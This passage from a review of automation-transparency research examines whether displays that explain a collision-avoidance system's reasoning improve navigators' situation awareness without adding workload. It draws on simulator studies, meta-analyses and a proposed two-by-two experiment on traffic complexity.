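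Workload rose in only two of the papers. The others that reported it found no change or a reduction. One of the two increases was in the robot experiment, where the more transparent messages added the robot's expected outcome, so that "I will turn right" became "I will turn right in order to avoid a collision". This gave people more to read but did not improve SA, probably because most of them would have guessed the reason.

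The other increase is a bigger problem for the argument. People monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers, using displays that could show its motives, predictions and uncertainty. With more information, their SA improved at levels 2 and 3, but their fixations also became longer, so the improvement seems to have taken more effort. However, they may only have spent longer reading, and another experiment that measured fixations found no such change.

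Five papers measured SA, workload and performance together. In three of them, some aspect of performance improved while SA stayed the same or rose and workload stayed the same or fell, although the third experiment in one of these, the nuclear paper, had the opposite result. In the fourth, the robot experiment, only workload changed. The fifth found no effect on any of the three.

Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency has a promising effect on SA and performance without adding workload, both when people respond to an agent's proposals and when they supervise it. They found no clear pattern when people watched an agent but could not intervene. The evidence for SA comes almost entirely from the supervision experiments, since only one of the proposal experiments measured it. A navigator who can overrule a collision-avoidance system is most like the people in the supervision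 experiments, which gives some reason to expect similar benefits on ships.

The claim about workload is harder to establish than the claim about SA, because it rests mostly on experiments that found no difference. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. An experiment that compares two groups of 20 people has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, conventionally called a medium effect. Several small experiments could therefore miss a real increase in workload. The reviewers could not pool the results for a more precise estimate, because many of the papers reported too few statistics.

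Twelve of the papers also used people without expertise in the task, often students, and one did not describe its participants. Only four used experts, who were car drivers in two papers, airline pilots in one and nuclear operators in one. Expertise could change the result in either direction. An experienced navigator recognises a crossing at a glance and so gains less from a label, but also has more spare capacity to read it.

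### Component and plant-wide automation in a nuclear control room

The three nuclear experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* are unusually relevant because licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of their control room. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, for example through interlocks that block an unsafe action. The transparent version showed this activity beside the components on the operators' usual displays, with some separate displays for detail. The second experiment also added spoken messages. In the third, an agent carried out whole procedures, such as starting up the plant from cold, and separate displays showed its current step, planned actions and history.

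| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Components | Components | Whole procedures |
| SA | No change | Better when messages explained why equipment had failed | No change |
| Workload | Lower | Lower | No change |
| Performance | Faster responses, more problems detected | Faster responses, more problems detected | Fewer problems detected, fewer checks |

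The first two experiments measured SA with SART, while the third tested how well operators could follow the plant's processes, so comparing the SA results directly is risky. The reversal in performance is harder to dismiss. In the third experiment, operators with more information about the agent noticed fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators lacked the capacity to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away.

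In the third experiment, the automation took on a larger job than in the second, and more of the information about it moved to separate screens. It is unclear from the results which change caused the harm. A collision-avoidance system resembles the agent in the third experiment, since it takes over a whole procedure that the navigator used to perform. But the ship displays with transparency layers put much of their information on the radar picture, as the first two experiments did with the plant's components. The ship displays may therefore avoid the problem if the layout caused it. But if the cause was having to follow both an agent and the process it controls, a navigator who must watch both the system and the sea will face the same problem.

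### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments statistically. It usually converts each result to a standard scale, such as

d = (mean with transparency − mean without) / standard deviation,

and then calculates a weighted average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) covered many more experiments than the earlier reviews. It found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Transparency also increased SA and made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

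Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was more sceptical. She counts 81 studies in the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues and describes its statistical claims about SA, workload, trust and performance as partial. Her own meta-analysis was stricter. It included only randomised controlled trials and grouped them by how many types of information the transparent display added, so that displays adding one type were not averaged with displays adding five. Her criteria left 46 experiments, of which only 12 measured SA.

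In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from ten experiments she judged comparable that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because ten varied experiments leave a wide margin of error. She had not yet pooled the results for SA or workload, so her work does not contradict the finding that SA increased, but it casts doubt on a general rule that transparency helps. She attributes much of the difficulty to experiments that use "transparency" to mean very different things, and a large average across them would be little guide to the effect of any particular ship display.

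*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. Better SA is therefore a reasonable goal, but an experimenter can't assume that a supervisor who answers more SA questions correctly will also make better decisions.

### Newer experiments on effort and time

Some later experiments support the claim that transparency can reduce workload. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants agreed or disagreed with automated advice about missions for uninhabited vehicles. They decided faster and rated their workload lower with the more transparent display. Information that helps people compare options can evidently save more effort than it takes to use, at least when comparing those options is their only task.

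Transparency may not solve the problem of time pressure. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes a similar task in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The shorter limit increased workload and made people use the advice less accurately. Higher transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit, perhaps because people need time to process the extra information. Navigators usually have minutes to decide, but may have only a few if they turn their attention to an encounter late.

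The Army experiment appears to be evidence against transparency, but its results are hard to interpret. The 24 aviators did four tasks at once, including answering radio calls and keeping fuel tanks level, while automation could take over individual tasks. The transparent version added a panel showing the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would start or stop helping. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and worsened projection, and recommended hiding such information by default.

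The averages in their own results suggest the opposite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SAGAT score for projection was about 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it, although the score for comprehension was lower with the panel (about 0.70, compared with 0.78). Only two of the workload measures differed reliably between the displays. Both were based on performance, and the aviators did better on both with the panel. Either the averages or the interpretation must be reversed. One possible source of the confusion is the composite of ten measures used for the workload conclusion. It was produced by principal components analysis, which does not determine which end of the scale means "more workload".

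Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for either side. It does repeat the disagreement between measures in the helicopter experiment: SAGAT scores changed with the display, but SART, NASA-TLX and pupil size showed no reliable change.

### A simulated ship on autopilot

The Berlin experiment by Müller-Plath and colleagues used a simulated ship to test how automation and a heavy workload affect SA. It did not vary transparency. Sixteen students with no boating licence navigated a 75-metre coastal trading vessel in a Danish fjord, steering one route by hand and following another on autopilot. Half had a light workload, with an occasional beep to ignore or alarm to cancel. The other half had more frequent interruptions and harder tasks, such as remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

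The simulator froze three times on each route for SAGAT questions. SA was lower on autopilot than under manual steering, and lower with the heavy workload than with the light one. The two effects were additive, so SA was lowest when students with the heavy workload were on autopilot. The experimenters found no sign that automation compensated for a heavy workload by freeing capacity, but with eight people in each workload group they could have missed a modest effect.

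Automation impaired projection most and had no reliable effect on perception as a whole, although students using autopilot were worse at saying how many vessels were close by. They were slightly better at recalling buildings on the shore, which suggests that their attention had shifted away from navigation rather than lapsed.

The projection result should be interpreted cautiously because it rests on only two questions, which asked how far away the next waypoint was and how the ship would change course there. A student who is steering has to know both, but a student using the autopilot does not. Neither question tested whether the student could foresee a collision. Müller-Plath and colleagues argue from their earlier research that students and professional officers do not differ systematically in such simulators. However, officers are trained to check the next leg of a route habitually, and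 these students had learned to handle the ship only that day.

The result still suggests that a display does not produce SA by itself. The answers to both projection questions were available on the electronic chart until the simulator froze, yet the students did worse on autopilot than when they steered by hand.

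## Experiments that showed the layers to navigators

In three Norwegian studies, people trained to navigate ships tested displays for supervising a collision-avoidance system. Students in the earliest study saw only a proposed route, and the later two studies added transparency layers.

### Seven students and a dotted red line

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset studied how well navigators understand a system that shows them only a route. For *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, they recruited seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. They asked the students to imagine working in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships whose positions they knew but whose traffic they had not been following. When the software on one ship needed a navigator to verify its intention, it raised a red flag.

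The student then went to a full bridge simulator with a 120-degree view, a radar and two electronic charts, one of which showed the suggested route as a dotted red line. The student had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre, and could let the plan run or choose a different manoeuvre.

The software was a mock-up. An experienced navigator had chosen the routes in advance, and the autopilot followed them unless the student intervened. The traffic came from documented situations in a fjord in western Norway, where the ship crossed a coastal ferry route. In four of the eight scenarios, the suggested route was not the best solution, although following it would not have caused a collision.

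Afterwards the students answered each question by marking a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Question | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the system? | 60 | 20 and 88 |
| How reliable is it? | 61 | 19 and 98 |
| How easily could you understand how it arrived at its suggestion? | 59 | 21 and 78 |
| How well do you understand how it builds its picture of the traffic? | 40 | 11 and 69 |
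| How important is it to understand its reasoning? | 87 | 65 and 100 |
| How comfortable would you be relying on it for critical decisions? | 44 | 16 and 75 |

A score of 59 for understanding the reasoning seems high for a display that gave no reasons, but the students explained in interviews that they could often work out the solution from the traffic and the COLREGs. They were therefore inferring a reason for the manoeuvre, which may not have been the system's own. This works worst when the navigator and the system disagree, which is when the navigator most needs an explanation. When Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset asked whether any suggestion had been misleading, two students said no, even though half the routes were inferior.

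Five students found the reasoning much harder to follow when the system took more than one ship into account. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The route passed behind the nearer ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the other, but students thought it turned to port and passed ahead of both.

A route on a chart shows where own ship will go, but not where the other ships will be when it gets there. Suppose own ship heads north at 12 knots, and a target two miles north and two miles east of it heads west at the same speed. The system plans a turn of about 27 degrees to starboard, onto a track that passes one mile west of the target's present position. On a still chart, this track appears to cross ahead of the target. But own ship needs 11 minutes to reach that point, and by then the target has gone by, so own ship crosses more than a mile behind it.

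All seven students asked for a "trial function" that would let them fast-forward the encounter and see how the manoeuvre turned out. Another proposal was a pair of animations, one of the suggested manoeuvre and one of what would happen if own ship did nothing. Four students wanted to know which COLREGs rules the system had applied and why it had suggested the manoeuvre, three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted a ranked list of possible actions.

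The analysis layer van de Merwe and colleagues designed already provides much of this. The six-minute steps in their decision layer would have prevented the students' misreading only if the display had also shown the targets' predicted positions at the same times.

The study did not compare the display with a fuller one or test situation awareness. It is good evidence of what these students felt was missing, but it cannot show what they would have gained from having that information.

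### Why navigators preferred forecasts

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter, van de Merwe and Park tested layers that met several of these requests. The layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of the operation. Nautical students and licensed navigators tried them in simulator experiments, and the researchers measured the participants' SA with SAGAT and asked how satisfied they were with the displays.

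In *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen (2024) showed a Norwegian audience example layers that follow the three levels of situation awareness, so they are sorted by what the navigator should gain. Van de Merwe's earlier layers instead follow the stages of the system's processing. A simulation of the next ten minutes would belong to level 3, because it helps the navigator project how the situation will develop.

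Participants preferred the layers that support projection. However, SA did not improve at every level, and the researchers noticed a tendency toward passive decision-making. The article's abstract gives only the direction of these results, without scores or the number of participants. Madsen's slides list "Improved SA level 3" and better performance among the lessons of this line of work, but do not name the experiment behind either. If the first lesson comes from this experiment, the SA improvement was in projection.

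Participants had good reasons to like the forecasts. Radar and AIS already show where other ships are and how they are moving, and a trained navigator can usually tell which ship gives way, so labels for these facts save a little time but tell the navigator little that is new. Predicting the outcome of a planned manoeuvre is harder. The usual CPA assumes that both ships hold course and speed, so it does not apply to a plan with two turns. The navigator has to imagine own ship and every target moving at once, and the students in the earlier study made mistakes in doing this. A simulation calculates these movements and shows whether the plan will keep the ship clear.

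The same convenience could explain why SA improved unevenly. A simulation shows navigators a target's future path, which they could otherwise project only after noticing the target and understanding what it was doing. A navigator who has just watched own ship pass a mile behind a ferry in the simulation can answer a SAGAT question about the passing distance without having noticed a third vessel near the edge of the chart. Watching the simulation also takes time away from the present traffic, so perception scores could stay flat or even fall while projection scores rise.

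Trained navigators may also have answered most questions about perception correctly without any layers, which would leave little room for improvement. Or SAGAT may not have captured information that participants could have looked up. Choosing between these explanations would require the scores for each level of situation awareness and each layer. Whichever explanation is right, the navigators' preference for a layer doesn't prove that it makes them better informed.

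### What passive decision-making could consist of

The most worrying result is the tendency toward passivity, but the abstract does not describe the behaviour. A navigator might let the plan run without judging it, doubt the plan but hesitate to overrule the system, or keep waiting for the display to make the decision clear. Better information could help a navigator who hesitates, but it might lead one who is waiting to wait longer.

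In the study with seven students, the autopilot carried out the route unless someone intervened, so the ship would have followed the same track whether a student had checked the plan and agreed with it, was still undecided when the time ran out, or had never checked it. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by requiring explicit consent, or by asking for the navigator's own plan before showing the system's.

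In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people online from the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents first looked at chart and AIS pictures of an encounter and described what they would do. They then saw the pictures again with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

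Most respondents disagreed that seeing the assistant had changed what they intended to do. The median answer was 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a slight shift towards agreement in a busier, more ambiguous encounter. Forming a view first may well protect people from passively adopting the machine's, but these answers are limited evidence of that. The assistant was always right and the respondents' own decisions generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their minds. They were also judging still pictures rather than live encounters.

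The respondents still worried that others would become passive. In the open comments, one feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. A short simulator session can't confirm or rule out these expectations about long-term use.

The simulator may also make people passive. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a study in which 82.5 per cent of cadets and 66.6 per cent of experienced navigators reported only slight trust. Yet many went on trusting compromised systems in the first simulations, partly because instructors had prepared the simulators and trainees rarely questioned the set-up. Participants in a transparency experiment may similarly assume that the researchers would not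 give them a faulty system. This bias doesn't make the result irrelevant to real ships, because a crew might make the same assumption about equipment that a classification society has approved.

A supervisor should leave a sound plan alone, and Madsen's slides include refraining from intervention when necessary among their lessons. Zhang and colleagues likewise count an unnecessary takeover as an unsafe action, alongside taking over at the wrong time and failing to take over when required. To show that the layers make navigators dangerously passive, an experimenter would have to find that navigators with the layers let more bad plans through than navigators without them.

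### The experiment with 34 navigators

Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, bears most directly on whether transparency can improve SA without adding workload. Van de Merwe tested the transparency model's effects on SA, mental workload and task performance in a single controlled experiment with 34 navigators.

Van de Merwe found that transparency affected SA and task performance, but found no effect on mental workload. In the thesis, Van de Merwe recommends transparency as a prerequisite for effective supervision, which implies that the effects were improvements. The experiment's detailed figures do not appear here, so the size of the improvements and the levels of SA affected are unclear.

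The result is consistent with the idea that transparency improves SA without increasing workload and, unlike most earlier results, it comes from people with expertise in the task. The support is weaker for workload than for SA, because the experiment could have missed a small increase in workload. The size of the increase it could have missed depends on its design. If every navigator used every display, 34 people would give roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change of half a standard deviation. If two groups of 17 each used a different display, the change would have to be about twice as large for the same chance of detection.

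### Where the studies differ

| Study | Participants | Display | Measures | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset | 7 students | Proposed route only | Ratings and interviews | Reasoning harder to follow with several ships; all wanted to fast-forward |
| Madsen, Brandsæter, van de Merwe and Park | Students and licensed navigators | Labels, diagrams and simulations | SAGAT and satisfaction | Uneven effect on SA; projection layers preferred; some passivity |
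| Van de Merwe | 34 navigators | Layers sorted by stage of processing | SA, workload and task performance | Effects on SA and performance, none on workload |

The results of the two experiments with layers may be compatible, although they seem to disagree about SA. If a display raised projection scores by 20 points, left comprehension scores unchanged and lowered perception scores by 5, the average SA score across the three levels would rise by 5 points. A researcher could correctly report that transparency improves SA, using the average, or that the improvement is uneven, using the scores for each level.

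The layers also differed in content. Van de Merwe's show the system's processing, so they should mainly help navigators answer questions about the system, whereas a simulation of the encounter mainly helps with questions about where the ships will be. If one experimenter asks which targets the system has taken into account and another asks how many ships are nearby, navigators using the same display could score well on one test and badly on the other.

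Experience could also matter. Zhang and colleagues describe simulator experiments in which spoken prompts improved beginner navigators' decision-making and their SA, measured with SAGAT. A beginner may need to hear about a ship that an experienced officer has already noticed. If the layers in Madsen and colleagues' study helped students with perception but gave licensed navigators nothing new, results for the whole group would understate the benefit to the students.

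Navigators' decisions may also depend on what they can see besides the layers. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, an operator in a bridge simulator at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, worked first from radar data alone and then with a camera that had a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, and said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. The seven students were meant to be working remotely, but they had a wide view from a bridge once they had answered the alarm. A supervisor ashore with a poor video link would find it harder to check a route in the same 60 seconds.

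The studies conflict less on workload than their conclusions suggest. Madsen and colleagues recommend balancing displayed information against the user's cognitive capabilities, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from the uneven SA results that designers must weigh transparency against workload. That advice is sensible, but uneven SA does not show that navigators were overloaded. They could have missed something because they were watching the simulation, without finding the task any harder.

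In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of extra effort. They concluded from a study of four experienced officers that explanations comparing the planned manoeuvre with an alternative can increase workload. This is consistent with the finding from the 34 navigators, because a navigator can take in a label at a glance but has to think about both manoeuvres to compare them.

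The studies also share researchers. Madsen co-wrote both the SAGAT study, with Van de Merwe, and the study of four officers. Such overlap is common in a small field and does not make the results wrong, but agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

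## How traffic complexity changes the supervisor's task

Most of the students in *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* found a proposed route much harder to understand when the system had taken several ships into account. A display that is adequate for one crossing ferry may therefore fail in a busy strait. Testing this requires a definition of complexity, but researchers use several, and these can give different results for the same encounter.

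### What makes an encounter complex

Van de Merwe and colleagues define complexity by own ship's freedom to manoeuvre. Complexity is low when own ship can turn in any direction to avoid the collision, and high when an obstacle such as a buoy or another vessel rules out some manoeuvres. A Delft thesis, *Supporting Human-Machine Interaction in Ship Collision Avoidance Systems*, uses a similar idea to measure risk. It proposes tracking own ship's "room-for-maneuver" so that the system can alert the crew before a collision becomes inevitable.

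A plan may be easier to judge when the ship has less room to manoeuvre. If a shoal to port and a ferry to starboard leave slowing down as the only safe option, a supervisor who has noticed both obstacles can check the plan quickly. Comparing three open options with different drawbacks may take longer. But a ship with little room has less margin if the supervisor misses an obstacle or the plan is wrong.

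Complexity can also mean the number of vessels. A group of n ships contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so own ship and one target make one pair, while own ship and four targets make ten. Six of those ten pairs do not include own ship, but a target that turns to avoid another target may turn towards own ship. Most pairs are harmless in practice, but the supervisor has to work out which ones are.

The difficulty of supervising traffic may depend on how vessels are arranged as well as how many there are. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* reports a simulated air traffic control experiment that varied the amount of traffic and the complexity of the airspace separately. Participants rated their workload higher in heavy traffic and in more complex airspace, except that ratings did not rise between the medium and high complexity levels. The medium-complexity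 airspace concentrated the same number of flights on fewer routes, and this local crowding may have cancelled out the expected difference. Similarly, four ships converging on a harbour entrance could be harder to supervise than ten spread across a bay.

A supervisor ashore may also supervise more than one own ship. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 gamers and navigators in simulated emergencies. Each participant first took over when the automation handed them control, and later had to detect a critical event unprompted. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, and when they had no decision support. Neither group did better overall. Supervising three ships can thus be demanding even if each has simple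 traffic around it. Software can recommend a manoeuvre without giving reasons, so the benefit of decision support is not evidence for transparency.

Pharmer and colleagues graded each encounter by how much the passing distance would differ between a left turn and a right turn. The smaller the difference, the harder it is to see which turn is safer. This definition of complexity applies even with a single target in open water.

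In the crossing with the target four miles north and four miles east, own ship passes about 1.5 nautical miles from the target whether it turns 40 degrees to port or to starboard after five minutes. The supervisor has to choose on other grounds, such as the COLREGs' preference for not passing ahead. If the target starts one mile further west, own ship passes about 1.9 miles from it after the starboard turn but only about 0.5 miles after the port turn, so the choice is easy. Both versions have the same number of ships and the same room to manoeuvre.

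Close decisions are also hard for software, because a small error in a target's measured course can reverse the order of two nearly equal options. Pharmer and colleagues made their decision aid less reliable in harder encounters to reflect this. It gave wrong advice in five of 12 difficult encounters, three of 11 moderate ones and none of the nine easy ones. This is realistic, but if people decide differently in difficult encounters, the cause could be the harder judgement or the less reliable advice.

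### Seventy situations with one conflict at a time

To prepare for an experiment on transparency, van de Merwe and colleagues created 70 traffic situations, 35 of low complexity and 35 of high complexity. They based 22 on head-on encounters, 24 on crossings and 24 on overtaking. Within each type, they varied details such as traffic density, the presence of land and whether the target could manoeuvre freely. They wrote eight situations specifically to make own ship the stand-on vessel, and 12 situations contained no collision risk. They varied the situations to keep participants from becoming familiar with them, because familiarity could have distorted the results.

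A navigator with five years of experience built the situations in a desktop simulator. Two independent navigators, with five and eight years of experience, then reviewed them in a day-and-a-half workshop. For each situation, they said whether there was a risk of collision, what type of encounter it was and whether own ship should give way or stand on. They also rated each situation's realism, complexity and likelihood on seven-point scales.

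The researchers compared the complexity they had intended with the complexity that navigators perceived, and revised the situations after discussing the discrepancies. Two reviewers can reveal that a situation is unrealistic or ambiguous, but they are too few to establish that navigators in general find the high-complexity half of the situations harder.

The definition of complexity also changes slightly when own ship is the stand-on vessel. One crossing counts as highly complex because an obstacle limits the target's room to get out of the way. This makes sense, since own ship is supposed to hold its course and its safety depends on what the target can do. The supervisor then has to predict whether another crew will manage to act in time, instead of checking the system's choice among limited options as they do when own ship gives way.

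Van de Merwe and colleagues deliberately left out several complications. Own ship is in direct conflict with only one vessel at a time, never has to give way to one ship while standing on for another, and is never restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. The situations also exclude the risk of running aground, bad weather and technical failures.

These limits make the results easier to interpret. If the complex situations had combined three conflicts with fog and a failed radar, nobody could tell which of these caused a change in performance. But "high complexity" here means that own ship has little room to manoeuvre, not that it has several conflicts to resolve at once. The students' most confusing scenario, with two ships approaching from starboard, has no close equivalent in the set. A display that works well in all 70 situations could still fail when a manoeuvre to avoid one ship creates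 a problem with another.

### Fifty-six trials in a Norwegian fjord

A simulator experiment in Storfjorden, a fjord in western Norway, included simultaneous conflicts, which the 70 situations did not. In one scenario, own ship had to give way to a ferry on its starboard side, while a ship on its port side had to give way to own ship. A third vessel posed no risk. The system correctly planned to pass behind the ferry, so the right response for the supervisor was not to intervene.

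The researchers chose eight challenging scenarios from records of 1,010 ferry crossings. In several of these scenarios, the real ships had departed from the COLREGs. Seven navigators each supervised all eight in random order, which gave 56 trials. Own ship was an 80-metre container vessel with good manoeuvrability, in water three to four nautical miles wide.

As in the student study, each navigator came to the bridge after an alert and could take over or let the autopilot follow the proposed route. The manoeuvre began one to two minutes after the alert. In some scenarios the plan was to hold course and speed. Three experts had independently assessed the proposed manoeuvres, so the researchers could judge each decision against those assessments.

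To count missed and unnecessary interventions separately, the researchers calculated two scores:

sensitivity = timely interventions that were needed / all trials that needed an intervention

specificity = trials correctly left alone / all trials that needed no intervention

Accuracy is the share of all trials in which the navigator made the right decision. The experiment's totals imply that four of the eight scenarios needed an intervention. One navigator intervened in seven scenarios, including all four that needed it. That navigator's sensitivity was 1 (4/4), but the other three interventions were unnecessary, so specificity was 0.25 (1/4). Accuracy was about 0.63 (5/8).

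Another navigator intervened only twice, so their sensitivity could not have been above 0.5. The researchers suspected that some participants distrusted the system while others relied on it too much. An average across the seven would hide this difference. It matters for design because a display that encourages intervention would help the second navigator but worsen the first one's performance.

Accuracy also depends on how often the system is wrong. Half the plans in this experiment were bad, so a navigator who never intervened would have had an accuracy of 0.5. If a system at sea made a bad plan in only one encounter in 100, the same navigator would have an accuracy of 0.99 despite missing every dangerous plan. In 10,000 such encounters, a navigator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 would catch 75 of the 100 bad plans but also overrule 2,475 good ones. Most of this navigator's interventions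 would be unnecessary, although the same sensitivity and specificity look respectable in the simulator.

### Where the navigators went wrong

Accuracy varied widely between scenarios. In scenario 8, all seven navigators correctly intervened, so accuracy was 1. In scenario 5, five of the seven intervened although the experts thought it unnecessary, so accuracy was 2/7, or 0.29.

Scenario 5 was difficult partly because a ferry broke the rules by giving way to a larger cruise ship in a crossing where the ferry was the stand-on vessel. A supervisor who applied Rule 15 correctly would have predicted the wrong track for the ferry. The researchers' method lets the experts replay a scenario before judging it, which the navigators could not do. An intervention that was unnecessary in hindsight might therefore have been reasonable at the time.

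Two of the unnecessary interventions brought own ship dangerously close to another vessel. In interviews afterwards, the navigators were unaware of this and believed their actions and SA had been adequate. A self-rating such as SART would probably not have revealed the problem.

The specificity score overstates the seriousness of some other interventions. Several navigators who intervened unnecessarily said they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. They may have agreed with the system's plan but disliked waiting for it to start. The score counts this as the same error as rejecting a good plan. The researchers suggest letting the supervisor approve a plan and have the system execute it promptly, which would distinguish the two cases and remove the need for some takeovers.

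The researchers concluded that navigators supervised well in simple traffic and less well in complex traffic. They call an encounter simple when a navigator can work out the system's reasoning from its plan. For example, if the system turns to starboard for a single crossing ship, it has evidently detected the ship and determined that it must give way. With more ships, several lines of reasoning could lead to the same route.

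This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Defining complexity by how hard the reasoning is to infer comes close to assuming that complex encounters are hard to supervise. A count of vessels or a measure of room to manoeuvre, fixed before the trials, would give a more independent test. Each scenario also had only seven decisions. If the navigators had decided by tossing coins, five or more of them would have intervened in a given scenario about 23 per cent of the time, so the result in scenario 5 could easily be partly chance. The perfect score in scenario 8 is much harder to explain by chance, but it doesn't show that everyone understood the system's reasoning, because the plan may just have looked bad.

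After the trials, the navigators rated how well they had understood the system's reasoning. These ratings were not clearly related to how often they intervened or how accurate they were. With seven people, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, designers should not take a navigator's feeling of understanding as proof that a display works.

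These navigators were probably the same people as the students in *Decision Transparency*, although the researchers do not say so. Both experiments had the same numbers of participants and scenarios, and the same ferry crossing, display, share of inferior plans and funding. The researchers call these navigators "second-year deck officers", which could also describe the final-year students. It is safest to count them as one group of seven. In that case, the students' difficulty in following the reasoning and the navigators' poorer decisions in complex traffic would not independently confirm each other.

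### Harder supervision does not make transparency more useful

The Storfjorden experiment supports the claim that complexity makes supervision harder. It varied the traffic, but every navigator saw the same minimal display, so it cannot show whether a fuller display would have helped, or whether it would have helped most in complex traffic. The researchers do recommend better explanations of the system's decisions.

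There are good reasons to expect transparency to help more in complex traffic. A label adds little with only one target, but with four, marking the two that the system rates as important could save a lot of searching. Van de Merwe and colleagues' second transparency layer includes an indicator of own ship's room to manoeuvre, which is also most informative when that room is limited.

There are equally good reasons to expect transparency to help less in complex traffic. A display that labels every target fills up as traffic increases, when the navigator has the least attention to spare. If two labels overlap in a crowded channel, reading them could take longer than looking at the ships. Complex traffic may also change which information is useful. In scenario 5, a label stating the rule that applied to the ferry would have been correct but misleading, while a warning that the ferry had begun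 to turn could have helped.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* includes an experiment with 34 navigators that is relevant to whether traffic complexity changes the benefit of transparency, but the article on that experiment was not usable for this report. Jose and colleagues tried explanations in both single-vessel and multi-vessel encounters, but with only four officers.

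### A test with four conditions

To find out whether the benefit of transparency depends on complexity, an experimenter has to vary both. The simplest way is a two-by-two design, in which navigators supervise simple and complex encounters, some with only a proposed route and some with transparency layers added. This gives four average scores and two benefits, one for each kind of traffic. The difference between the benefits is the interaction:

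interaction = (complex with layers − complex with route only) − (simple with layers − simple with route only)

The invented scores below are percentages of correct decisions. They show three patterns that such an experiment could find.

| Effect of layers | Simple, route only | Simple, with layers | Complex, route only | Complex, with layers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal help in both | 75 | 85 | 55 | 65 | 0 |
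| More help in complex traffic | 75 | 80 | 55 | 75 | +15 |
| Help in simple traffic, harm in complex | 75 | 85 | 55 | 50 | −15 |

The scores with only a route are the same in every row. They correspond to what the Storfjorden researchers measured, so their results fit all three patterns equally well. The researchers proposed a follow-up in which navigators would see each scenario's route either alone or with marks on the targets the system had taken into account. Some scenarios would include a ship the system had missed. Running this comparison in both simple and complex traffic would complete the design.

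The experimenter would need to keep the share of bad plans equal in simple and complex traffic. Otherwise the layers might seem more useful in complex traffic only because there were more errors to find. Each navigator should also see different but comparable encounters on each of the two displays, since someone who has already watched an encounter knows how it ends. Van de Merwe and colleagues' 70 situations would be a good starting point, although a test of simultaneous conflicts would need new situations.

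Very easy encounters can create a misleading interaction between transparency and traffic complexity. If navigators already make the right decision 95 per cent of the time when shown only a route, the transparency layers can raise their accuracy by at most five percentage points. A larger gain in complex traffic might only reflect the greater room for improvement. Recording decision times would help, because the layers could make easy decisions faster without making them more accurate.

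SA and workload should be scored separately in all four conditions. If the layers overload navigators in complex traffic, they should raise workload more there than in simple traffic, and SA may fall. If decisions get worse while workload stays the same, overload is less likely to be the cause, and the navigators may have been looking at the wrong part of the display.

Even a well-designed experiment needs many participants to detect an interaction. If navigators' benefits in the two kinds of traffic vary independently and by similar amounts, the difference between the benefits has twice the standard error of their average. Detecting a difference as large as the average benefit then takes about four times as many people, or about 136 navigators if 34 were enough to detect the average benefit. Pharmer and colleagues ran an experiment with 56 students that combined the presence or absence of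 a confidence score with three levels of difficulty, but they do not report whether the effect of the score depended on difficulty.

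## Explaining a manoeuvre by comparing it with an alternative

If a system turns a ship to starboard, a navigator who would have slowed down or turned to port will want to know why. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one manoeuvre instead of a named alternative. Jose and colleagues developed a way to produce such explanations from a planner's calculations, and showed the results to four experienced officers.

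### Why this turn and not another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, argues that people who ask why something happened usually have in mind something else that could have happened. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, it calls the event that occurred the fact and the alternative that did not occur the foil.

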